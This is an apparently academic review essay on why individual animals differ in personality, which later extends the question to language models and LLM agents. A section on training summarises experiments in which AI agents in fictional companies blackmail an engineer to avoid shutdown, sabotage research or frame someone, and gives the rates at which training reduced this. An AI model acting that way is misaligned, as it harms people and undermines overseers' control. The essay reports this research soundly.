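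The link between state and personality may also form early in life. A chick that went hungry might stay bold for life even after it has caught up in weight, so its adult weight would not explain its boldness. To test this, researchers can change the food supply of young animals, wait until their bodies no longer differ, and then see whether their behaviour still differs. Moran and colleagues found that the effect of poor condition depended on the life stage at which researchers had changed the animals' diet. The test has to continue well into adulthood because some effects of early experience on personality are only temporary, as Sih and colleagues note.

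Finally, the relevant state may lie outside the body. Niemelä and Dingemanse's 5% covers only intrinsic states, but a state can also be a good territory, a dangerous neighbourhood or a bird's place in its group. Surroundings can also change which traits go together. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* reports a pace-of-life syndrome in urban water fleas but not in rural ones. More exploratory lemon sharks fed in riskier ways and traded survival for growth where predators were few, but not where predators were more common.

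Researchers could test this defence by swapping animals between territories. If the territory is the state, a bird moved from a poor territory to a good one should start to behave like the birds already on good ones. If it keeps its old behaviour, either the cause lies in the bird or its surroundings affected it earlier in life.

Past experience is harder to classify because it comes from the surroundings but stays with the animal. *Experience-dependent shifts in behavioural decision-making following repeated captures in a wild mammal* (2026) reports that wild mice change their decisions after researchers have caught them several times. Weighing the mice or testing their blood would not reveal this state, and measuring their personality can alter it.

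Dingemanse and Wolf suggest a broader test that does not require an experiment. If differences in state cause personality, animals should differ most in behaviour where they differ most in state. For example, if all the animals in a population grow at about the same rate, they should vary little in the behaviours that depend on growth.

### Helpers and breeders on Cousin Island

The Seychelles warbler is a good species for testing whether breeding prospects shape personality. About 320 birds live on Cousin Island in around 115 territories, each usually with one main breeding pair. Birds that cannot find a breeding vacancy often stay in a group as subordinates, and because some of them help raise young that are not their own, the species is called a cooperative breeder. Subordinates may have most of their breeding ahead of them. The birds rarely leave the island, and researchers have a 98%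 chance of seeing a surviving adult again each year, so they can measure survival and reproduction unusually well.

Edwards and colleagues tested the warblers in a tent with three artificial trees, then added a pink toy to see how they reacted to a strange object. Repeatability was 0.23 for exploring the tent and 0.37 for the test with the toy, and the between-individual correlation between the two was 0.51. Repeatability was close to zero for how much a bird struggled in a bag and how quickly it flew off after release.

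An earlier study of the same population had linked exploration to asset protection but not to social status. In the later tests, older birds explored the tent more, as we would expect if they had less future reproduction to protect. Subordinate birds tended to explore less than main breeders. They may have been protecting their chance of breeding later, but low-ranking birds could equally be cautious for social reasons.

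Neither pattern explains lifelong differences between birds by itself, because every bird grows older and a subordinate can become a breeder. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by testing the same birds before and after a territory becomes vacant. Asset protection predicts that a bird's exploration will change with its prospects for future reproduction, even when its rank stays the same.

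An animal's prospects and the dangers it faces do not always explain why individuals behave differently. In winter, extra fat helps great tits avoid starvation but makes it harder for them to escape hawks. Moiron Cacharron found that wild birds put on weight early in the day, as expected if starvation is the greater threat. But they all did so in much the same way, so this trade-off could not explain why some visited feeders more than others.

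### Mutation without an advantage

According to all the explanations so far, the differences between animals, or at least the rules that produce them, have some benefit. According to the main non-adaptive explanation, mutation–selection balance, selection removes less successful types but mutation keeps producing more of them.

Suppose one in 100,000 animals is born with a new mutation in a certain gene that makes it too timid, and that carriers leave 1% fewer offspring than other animals. In a population of a million with 1,000 carriers, selection removes about 10 carriers per generation and mutation adds about 10, so the number stays the same. In general, the share of carriers settles at

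u ÷ s

where u is the mutation rate and s is the proportion of offspring that carriers lose.

A share of one in 1,000 is small, but many genes may affect behaviour. If 1,000 genes worked like this one, and we count one copy of each per animal, the average animal would carry one such mutation. About 37% of animals would have none, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more. The animals would differ in timidity all their lives and pass the differences on to their offspring, even though timidity had no advantage in any year, place or state. If the same mutations also made animals less aggressive, the result would be a behavioural syndrome.

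This explanation works only if there are enough genes involved and selection is weak enough to produce the variation we see. It also covers only the inherited half of personality. It is hard to distinguish from state-based theories, because harmful mutations can affect behaviour through an animal's condition. If animals with fewer mutations are healthier, and healthy animals are bolder, bold animals will live longer, as Moiron and colleagues found in the wild. Bold animals would also live longer if they had been lucky in finding food.

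The clearest way to tell mutation–selection balance from an advantage of rarity is to change how common a type is. If researchers make timid animals rarer than usual, an advantage of rarity should help those animals recover quickly. Under mutation–selection balance, being rare doesn't help them, and they return only as fast as new mutations arise. Genetic data can also help, because mutation–selection balance should produce many rare variants, each somewhat harmful, whereas an advantage of rarity can keep a few variants common, as it may with the rover and sitter forms of the fruit fly gene.

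Comparing inbred and outbred animals could also help show whether timidity comes from harmful mutations. Many such mutations have little effect in animals that also carry a normal copy of the gene, but the young of close relatives often inherit two faulty copies. If these mutations cause timidity, inbred animals should be more timid on average. However, inbreeding also weakens animals, and weakness alone may change their behaviour, so the animals compared would have to be in similar condition.

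Simply comparing the success of bold and shy animals is much less promising. A study would need almost 40,000 animals of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 49% survival. The great tit study in section 5 had 3,551 birds across five populations. A field study that finds no difference between the types therefore cannot show that they do equally well. Selection too weak for the study to detect could still remove one type over many generations if mutation did not replace that type.

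## Ten language models compared: differences produced by training

Most of the explanations so far depend on reproduction, survival or a body. Language models have none of these, yet they also differ from one another in lasting ways. A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text it receives into probabilities for the next word. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of mostly human writing well. They then train it further on the behaviour they want, using example conversations and scores for its answers. After release, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same in every copy. A copy may still answer the same question differently the second time, mainly because the program picks words at random according to their probabilities.

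### Rating 107,083 words

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked whether models differ in how they judge particular things or only in how they tend to answer. In an earlier study, a program trained to identify which model had written a text was right 97% of the time, but it relied mostly on characteristic phrases and formatting.

Kriegmair and Wulff had ten language models, all with weights anyone can download, rate words on 14 scales psychologists developed for people. The scales include how funny a word is, how masculine or feminine it is, and how strongly people experience what it refers to by hearing. Each model rated 107,083 words five times on each scale and had to answer with a single number. This produced 74.9 million valid ratings.

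The researchers then split every rating into an overall average and four other parts. Suppose a model gives "thunder" a 4 on the hearing scale, which runs from 0 to 5:

| Part of the rating | Example |
|---|---|
| Average of all ratings on the scale | 2 |
| Shared view: all models together rate "thunder" above average | +2 |
| General tendency: this model gives lower ratings than others | −0.5 |
| Idiosyncrasy: this model rates "thunder" higher than the lines above predict | +1 |
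| Chance: this answer is below the model's own average for "thunder" | −0.5 |
| Rating | 4 |

The shared view accounted for 32.1% of the variation in ratings, and idiosyncrasy for an average of 16.9%. General tendencies and chance made up the remaining half. Idiosyncrasy was lowest for how positive or negative a word is (4.8%) and highest for how masculine or feminine it is (34.0%). As a check, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without any idiosyncrasy, and the method attributed less than 0.033% of the variation to it.

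Next they tested whether a model's deviations on different scales are related. They predicted its deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, then repeated the prediction using the other models' deviations. The model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variation as those of other models. These ratios suggest that each model has its own pattern of deviations, but they do not show how good the predictions were, since explaining 2% of the variation instead of 1% also gives a ratio of 2.

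The pattern may simply reflect differences in how the models interpret ambiguous words. If one model takes "bat" to mean the animal and another takes it to mean the sports equipment, their ratings will differ on several scales at once. That difference would last, but it would hardly count as a difference in character. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the analysis with words that have only one meaning.

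### Why 16.9% is not a repeatability

It is tempting to set the 16.9% beside the average repeatability of animal behaviour, 0.37, but the two numbers measure different things. Repeatability in a single test covers every lasting difference between individuals, whether general or specific to that test. For language models, it would be the share of variation in the ratings of one word that lies between models:

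repeatability for one word = (general tendency + idiosyncrasy) ÷ (general tendency + idiosyncrasy + chance)

The result depends on how the remaining half of the variation divides between general tendency and chance. With idiosyncrasy at 17% and the shared view at 32%, two invented divisions give these values:

| General tendency and chance | Repeatability for one word | Share due to general tendency |
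|---|---|---|
| 20% and 31% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 5% and 46% | 0.32 | 0.07 |

The last column is closest to what we usually mean by a bold animal, one that is bolder than others in every situation. Kriegmair and Wulff treat this part as a bias to remove, because a model that gives high numbers to everything may only have a habit of doing so. That is reasonable for loudness but less obvious for morality, where general tendencies were substantial, because a model that connects every word with morality could be showing something like a character trait. What they call individuality is closer to differences in reaction norms, or how individuals respond to changes in their situation.

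Chance variation also has a different source in language models. A bird may explore less on its second test because it is hungry, tired or used to the room. When a language model receives the same text twice, its answers differ only because of randomness in choosing words. Developers can turn this randomness off, which would bring repeatability close to 1 without changing the models.

Kriegmair and Wulff also did not vary the context. They used one fixed wording for each scale, so some of the idiosyncrasy could come from how a model reacts to that wording. For example, the scale for excitement ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm". Some models may occasionally have read it the other way round, which would count as idiosyncrasy and could help explain why idiosyncrasy was unusually high on this scale, at 22.6%. Rewording the scale could test this guess. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether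 the idiosyncrasies persist in other contexts or predict what a model does outside a rating task.

### Fixed weights and changing words

Consistency is puzzling in an animal because the animal could have changed. A language model's weights stay the same between tests, so the same text produces the same probabilities. This is enough to explain some of the model's consistency.

Fixed weights do not guarantee that a language model behaves consistently across contexts. A program that stored a randomly chosen answer to every possible question would never change, yet we could not predict its answer to one question from its answer to another. So we need to explain why a language model behaves similarly in different contexts, and why it sometimes behaves differently when only the wording changes. The second question partly reverses the one about animals, where the puzzle is why behaviour is not more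 flexible.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to language models and people in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. When they repeated the questionnaires, the models' scores varied significantly more than people's. The models also answered inconsistently when the researchers reworded the items. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model's personality depends on its input and lacks the long-term stability of a human one. Kriegmair and Wulff cite other studies in which models' scores shifted with the prompt's layout, the order of the answer options or the type of scale.

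Models can have lasting differences despite such shifts, because their scores can all change while their rank order stays the same, as when birds all explore more on a second test (section 1). But if one model scored higher for caution than another under one wording and lower under a second, we could say which was more cautious only for a given wording. The case for personality therefore depends on how often rewording changes the order. Researchers could test this by repeating the word ratings with several wordings of each scale and measuring how much of the variation comes from particular combinations of model and wording.

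Animals can fail such a test too. Great tits' exploration scores in a portable cage did not correlate with their scores in the laboratory room (section 5), although both tests were supposed to measure exploration. Questionnaires are also a doubtful test for language models, because psychologists designed them for people describing themselves. An unstable score may mean the model has no stable trait or the questionnaire does not measure one.

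Some rewordings also ask for different behaviour. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. With a plain request, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers they could classify. This fell to about 35% with the most effective rewordings, one of which told the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and more answers were impossible to classify. A model that becomes more original when asked to is following an instruction, so this is weaker evidence against a stable character than a change after a rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

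Real conversations vary in more ways than an experiment can. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses the values that Claude, the company's family of language models, expressed in 300,000 of them. It places these values on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour, and compares them between models, which differ in training, and between languages, which are part of the context. People who write in different languages may also ask about different things, so the comparison between languages has to allow for this.

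### When training carries over

If training gives a model a character, the model should show it in situations that the training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. In their tests, an AI works on its own in a fictional company and has a chance to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved. A token is a word or part of a word:

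| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of this kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice was the most informative case, because its effect carried over from ordinary conversation to an AI acting on its own. It also improved the model's behaviour most on a broader set of tests, where training on dilemmas like those in the table helped much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

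Training on ordinary documents also reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment, from 65% to 19%. Some of the documents discussed *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Others were stories about AIs behaving well, although none of the stories were about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits persisted through later training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Earlier models had learned good behaviour almost entirely from conversations, so when they had to act on their own, they fell back on what they had learned from predicting text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Results from Claude Sonnet 4 support this explanation, because it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also answered differently when asked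 what "you" think than when asked what "Claude" thinks. The trained character seems to depend partly on the name, which may help explain why a small change in the text can alter behaviour.

These experiments changed the training and measured the effect, so they are stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models. But they come from one company and cover a limited set of dilemmas. Other results are mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often carries over poorly to new situations. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

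Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these failures in longer conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not used. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too, which shows that they transfer between models but doesn't show that a single model's character stays consistent across situations.

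The experiments with Claude suggest that training on reasons and descriptions of character produces broader consistency than training on examples of correct behaviour alone, though Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

### Selection without offspring

Training can look like evolution because developers select among training methods. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, kept the methods that worked best and used them for later models, so a successful method can spread from one model to the next. But a model does not need to reproduce or survive to get its weights, since developers adjust them directly during training.

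The life-history explanation therefore has no obvious counterpart in language models. When a model blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down, its behavior fits better with a learned pattern than with asset protection, even though it may look like an animal protecting its future. Giving the AI another name or adding stories about well-behaved AIs to its training changes how often it misbehaves, and neither changes what the model has to lose. However, the experiments did not compare the two explanations.

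Mutation–selection balance may be a more useful idea from biology. Mutation can maintain differences between animals where selection is weak, and training may likewise leave differences between models where it hardly rewards one judgement over another. Developers have more reason to care whether a model recognises a word as negative than exactly how masculine it rates "table". This might explain why the models agreed so well on the first scale and so poorly on the second, but it is speculation, and a different wording might change the pattern.

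Kriegmair and Wulff compared finished models that differed in size, design, training text and later training, so they could not tell which of these produced the idiosyncrasies. Researchers could run a version of the clonal fish experiment by training the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers at the start. If the resulting models differed as much as the ten did, chance could explain the differences. A cheaper first step would be to compare related models. Two of the ten came from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, and shared training should make the models in each pair more alike than models from different companies.

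### The same river

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found a lot of similarity between different language models' answers to open-ended requests. If anything like an advantage of rarity acted on the models, they should give different answers to questions that have many good ones. The study put 100 requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers using a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. On a scale where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page. Even rephrased requests could lead to answers with the same phrases.

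Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these numbers are less impressive than they sound. Jiang's team noted that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer's team therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang's tests of single models. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

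The best-known example, metaphors about time, changed as well. Jiang's team had reported that these formed two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer's team classified 2,150 of the original team's own answers, a river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. A river appeared in 81% of newer models' answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human writing. Testing this would require knowing how often people choose the river. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

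The convergence is compatible with the differences in word ratings, since two people who both compare time to a river may still disagree about how funny the word "river" is. In the ratings, too, what the models had in common accounted for about twice as much variation as their individual differences.

The convergence is nevertheless evidence against a strong advantage of rarity, and the way models are usually trained helps explain the lack of one. Developers often score answers during training with a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. The score normally does not depend on how many other models would give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models matched people's judgements less well when the answers were similar in quality. They argue that a reward model may therefore score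 one answer higher than others that people like equally, and that training on such scores makes a model overuse that answer. They tested only the scores, so they did not show that training has this effect.

A rarity advantage would require scores that depend on what other models choose. Suppose the river metaphor scores 1 and a metaphor about a thief scores 0.95. If all developers train on these scores alone, every model should end up choosing the river. Now suppose each metaphor's score falls by 0.1 times the share of models that choose it. The two metaphors then score the same when 75% of models choose the river, because 1 − 0.075 and 0.95 − 0.025 are both 0.925. If more models chose the river, the thief would score higher. Both types would therefore persist, as in the hawk-dove game, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

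Something similar could arise in the market. A company may attract users by offering a model that differs from its competitors', and Kriegmair and Wulff note that major providers already offer distinct personality modes. But companies may also copy whatever succeeds, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that models could become more alike because they learn from the same data or from text that other models wrote. Neither study measured which of these effects is stronger.

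### Whether a trait needs an explanation

Biologists can call an animal bold without knowing why it is bold, because they define personality as a pattern in behaviour. By the same standard, we could call a language model cautious if it is more cautious than other models in many contexts. Researchers measured lasting differences between great tits long before they could explain them, and still cannot explain them fully. They needed those measurements to test any explanation. A wrong explanation can also mislead, as when the pace-of-life hypothesis led biologists to expect links between behaviour and lifespan that turned out to be weak or absent.

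But we can rely on a pattern only in contexts like those in which someone has measured it. We can usually assume that an animal will have the same body and much the same brain tomorrow, and that evolution has shaped its responses to common situations. We have less reason to assume that a language model's behaviour in one kind of text predicts its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best example. Its blackmail rate of nearly zero suggested a trustworthy character, but its training on similar dilemmas gave reason to doubt this, and the broader tests confirmed the doubt. The score alone could not show whether the model had learned to behave well in general or only in that kind of story.

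Kriegmair and Wulff raise the related objection that personality scores can mix a model's judgements with its habits of answering, and they propose better measurement as the remedy. They do not explain how any of the ten models acquired its idiosyncrasies, and they did not need to explain this to show that the idiosyncrasies exist.

Broader claims about a model's traits therefore need more explanation. Researchers can report that a model rates "thunder" higher than other models do under a certain wording without any theory. To call it cautious in general, they should test it in a wide range of contexts, including some unlike its training, and check that it ranks similarly among other models each time. To predict its behaviour in untested situations, they need some explanation of why it is cautious. That explanation can come from training instead of evolution, but knowing what a developer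 trained for is not enough. Anthropic itself warns that Claude may not always behave as its constitution intends.

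## Agents that share one language model but not their memories

Two agents can behave differently for a long time even if they run on the same language model. An agent here is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model writes, such as sending a message. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send it all the text it needs each time. In many agents, this text, called the model's context, includes a persona prompt (a fixed instruction to act as a certain character), notes the agent has written for itself and the recent conversation.

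Agents that share a language model have the same weights, much as clonal fish have the same genes. They allow a cleaner test than the fish of why individuals differ, because copies of the weights are identical and do not go through development. If two such agents behave differently, the cause must be their context or random word choice, and random choices can have a lasting effect only by changing the text the model receives later. Researchers can also change one part of the context and leave the rest unchanged, which is hardly possible with an animal's experience.

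### Fifty agents in ten identical worlds

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 such agents on a small social network. Each agent had the persona of an invented person, and all of them ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B. They had no task, but they could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for at least 65 hours each time.

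At set times, they saved a copy of every agent and gave the copy a battery of tests outside the running world, so the agents in the world never experienced the tests. Biologists cannot do this with wild mice, which change their decisions after repeated captures (section 7).

In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then kept to a few. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs per run interacted in at least seven consecutive hours. Twenty-three pairs did so in four or more of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept its usual number of lasting partners but picked them at random. The personas are the most likely reason, because the agents began every run with the same personas and no history. But when the team ran the same personas ten times on another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted that long in four or more runs, so the effect of a persona depends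 on the model's weights.

### Swapping personas and memories

To separate the persona from the notes, the team added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to another run. They then gave its notes to 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. In the reverse test, they combined the authoritarian persona with the notes of ordinary agents. The tests produced 105 measures, from which the team calculated how far each agent was from the average ordinary agent. On this scale, 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached:

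| Persona | Notes | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues conclude that each swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. If we measure from the typical ordinary agent (0.19) to the typical authoritarian one (0.90), new notes moved the recipient 59% of the way and a new persona 53%. The notes had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the difference was small. These distances alone don't show the direction of movement, but a two-dimensional plot of the results places the mixed agents between the two originals. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so we can't read them as the shares of behaviour due to notes and persona.

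It is less clear that the notes acted as a record of experience. The authoritarian agent wrote them in character, so they may repeat its opinions and work as a second persona prompt. The researchers acknowledge that persona and notes are linked, but still conclude that experience alone can change an agent's behaviour. They could test this more directly by swapping notes between two runs of the same agent, in which it kept its persona but met different agents. All 20 pairs also shared one extreme donor, and a milder one might give a different balance.

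### Restarting the world

An agent may answer tests differently without acting differently, so the team also restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state. They let it run for 24 hours without changes, then twice more with the notes and conversation history of one agent in another. By then the authoritarian agent had fallen silent:

| Persona | Notes and conversation | Actions in 24 hours |
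|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 |

The ordinary agent stopped acting as soon as it was given the other agent's past. The reverse swap affected activity much less, since 4 actions is closer to 0 than to 49. The texts the agents wrote before acting or deciding not to act give clearer support. Every such text from both mixed agents was closer in wording to those of the agent that supplied the past than to those of the agent that supplied the persona.

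A second swap involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. With Leonard's notes and conversation, Jacquelynn's persona sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 in the run without a swap. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's former partners. One of these partners, Mary, had sent Leonard's account 574 messages in the run without a swap. After the swap, she sent it none and began writing to Jacquelynn's account instead. How others treat an agent therefore helps keep its behaviour stable.

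When the team swapped only the persona prompts of these two agents, their activity changed about as much as when the team swapped their pasts, but they mostly kept their habits of writing publicly or privately. These live tests cover few agents. They also moved the notes together with the conversation, so a model that receives a long record of an agent doing nothing may continue that pattern whatever the notes contain.

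### Ten agents without personas

Lasting differences might also develop among agents that start without any persona. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, placed ten agents at random on a 50-by-50 grid. All ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and at first they differed only in name and position. At each step, an agent wrote a message to any others within five squares, summarised its situation for itself, and either moved or stayed.

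The researchers gave the agents the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types, before the first step and after the hundredth. At the start, nine agents had the same type and the tenth agent's type differed by one letter. At the end, the agents had five different types, and four agents shared the most common one. Agents in the same group also came to share invented details of their empty world, such as a cave or a hidden treasure.

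This early result is weak evidence of personality. Psychologists have long criticised the questionnaire, which turns each of four scales into an either/or choice. An agent that scores 49% on a scale gets a different letter from one that scores 51%, and the agents started close to the middle on three of the four scales. The five types come from a single run with one test at the end, so we do not know whether an agent would have had the same type 50 steps later.

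The team ran ten trials at each of several message ranges. Agents that could not receive messages ended up with fewer types, which suggests that interaction adds variety. But their most common type also differed from the one nearly all agents had at the start of the main run. An agent's own growing notes may therefore be enough to cause some of the change.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports a sharper contrast, with agents showing at least one of a list of behavioural traits in 64.3% of their messages in groups but only 4.2% when alone. However, the list includes agreeing with others and taking the lead, which an agent can hardly do by itself.

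### Whether roles last in a crowded bar

An advantage to being rare may not be enough to produce fixed roles (section 4). Rarity is also an advantage in a game named after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, where going to the bar is enjoyable only if few enough others go. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran the game ten times with 20 GPT-4o agents. The agents had no personas, and those inside the bar learned that it was uncomfortable whenever it held 12 or more agents.

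Attendance settled slightly above that limit in all ten runs. The agents adjusted to crowding. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those outside stayed put 39.0% of the time when there was room and 81.2% when there was not.

Most roles did not last. The same agent would invite others while walking to the bar, talk about waiting when it stood outside with a group, and write enthusiastic messages once it was inside. Takata and colleagues call this adaptation to the situation. But some agents stayed outside until the end, and in one run Agent 18 kept leaving the crowded bar to make room for others. With 20 agents in each of ten runs, we should expect a few unusual histories by chance. Researchers could test whether Agent 18 had become altruistic by putting it and its notes into a new group.

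One result suggests that behaviour can reinforce itself. When the bar first became crowded, agents that had been inside longer were more likely to stay, possibly because they had written notes about enjoying it. But agents more inclined to stay for any other reason would also have been inside longer, and recent arrivals were probably nearer the edge, where leaving takes fewer steps.

The game is also a poor test of whether rarity is an advantage, because the agents were not told to seek comfort. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in, so their behaviour seems to depend heavily on what the model had learned about bars. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave agents explicit scores and sorted 154 of them into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. But the agents ran on different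 models, and many had prompts that described them as, say, cautious or contrarian, so the types may simply reflect those differences.

### When a persona fades

The effect of a persona prompt can weaken during a conversation even if the prompt stays the same. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms in conversations of 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the models rated their own symptoms on a 36-point scale. Three language models that could not see the persona prompt rated the same symptoms based on the conversation.

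From turn 6 to turn 18, average self-ratings changed by no more than 0.2 points, but the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. A model can use the prompt, which is still in its context, to answer a questionnaire about its character, but its other replies also follow the style of the growing conversation. A stable self-report is therefore poor evidence of stable behaviour. The observers were language models, though their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 separate texts.

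In single-answer tests by the same team, the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in both kinds of rating, and the choice of model explained less than 3%. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, by Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), the model explained 49% and the patient it played explained 14%. The results probably differ because the ADHD personas in the first study ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, while all the patients in the second had eating disorders. These shares, like repeatability in animals, depend on how much the individuals differ from one another.

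The simulated patients' symptoms did not fade either. With four of the five models, the reported symptoms got slightly worse as the conversation went on, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. All the models also exaggerated the symptoms of the real patients in the case reports, so a consistent persona can still be inaccurate.

Developers also give their models a default persona, a helpful assistant. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly of programming, and inserted unrelated questions into copies of them. In one session, 17 of the 23 models tested answered less like an assistant than they did after meaningless text of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that normally says it has no favourite programming language might choose Python. The change often appeared by the first measurement and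 did not grow steadily. One short reminder usually reversed it.

Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change does not depend on what happened in a particular session. A context that shifts every agent in the same direction changes their average behaviour without giving them different personalities. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activity inside models and found that they drifted only slightly in conversations about coding, but much more in philosophical or therapy-like ones. Its findings on coding differ from those of Ding and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies measured different things.

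Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent named Paul that suddenly began to refer to Paul as someone else. Because of a software fault, the program had sent the persona prompt only at the start of a session, so later calls contained the conversation but not the prompt. When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, the agent malfunctioned in 37 of 40 sessions that contained automatic check-ins, compared with none of 20 in which the program sent the prompt with every call.

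A conversation can carry a persona for a while after the prompt is gone. After a conversation with a person in which Paul's character came through strongly, none of 20 agents without the prompt lost the persona on the next turn. But agents that seemed to have recovered from the fault often had not. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had the prompt.

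A model's weights limit how much a conversation can change its behavior. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 topics, mostly for 20 turns. Conversations by different models began alike and then moved toward a style characteristic of each model, and repeated debates ended similarly. When two different models debated, each tended to move toward the other's style, some much more than others. Conversation can therefore lead copies to behave alike instead of turning them into individuals, at least if they have no personas or separate histories to keep them apart.

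### Is any of this a state?

To count as a state in the biologists' sense, a part of an agent must change the costs and benefits of the agent's actions. To form a feedback loop, it must also influence behaviour, respond to behaviour and last long enough for the effects to return. The parts of an agent meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Alters behaviour | Altered by behaviour | How long it lasts | Changes costs and benefits |
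|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Normally not | Until someone changes the model | No |
| Persona prompt | Yes | Only if the agent can edit it | As long as the program sends it | Not by itself |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes, at every turn | Until it ends or the program shortens it | Sometimes |
| Stored notes | Yes | Yes | Until someone edits or deletes them | Sometimes |

Agents that run on one model have the same weights, so the weights cannot explain why the agents differ. The persona prompt can explain differences, and it resembles a stable state such as sex because an agent's actions usually don't change it. The conversation and the agent's notes are closer to labile (easily changed) states. The notes are more likely than the conversation to explain long-term differences because they can outlast it.

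The swaps show that agents' notes change their behaviour, and their behaviour changes their notes because they record what they do. But nobody has shown that this loop makes differences between agents grow, as positive feedback would in the equations of section 3. An agent that notes it enjoys arguing may argue more and write more such notes, or it may note that arguing drove its partners away and stop arguing.

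Researchers could find out by adding one sentence to an agent's notes, restarting the world many times with and without it, and measuring whether the difference in behaviour grows or fades. A second set of runs, in which the agent could not write new notes, would serve as a control, like the group of fattened animals in section 3. This experiment is much easier with agents than with animals because every run can start from the same copy.

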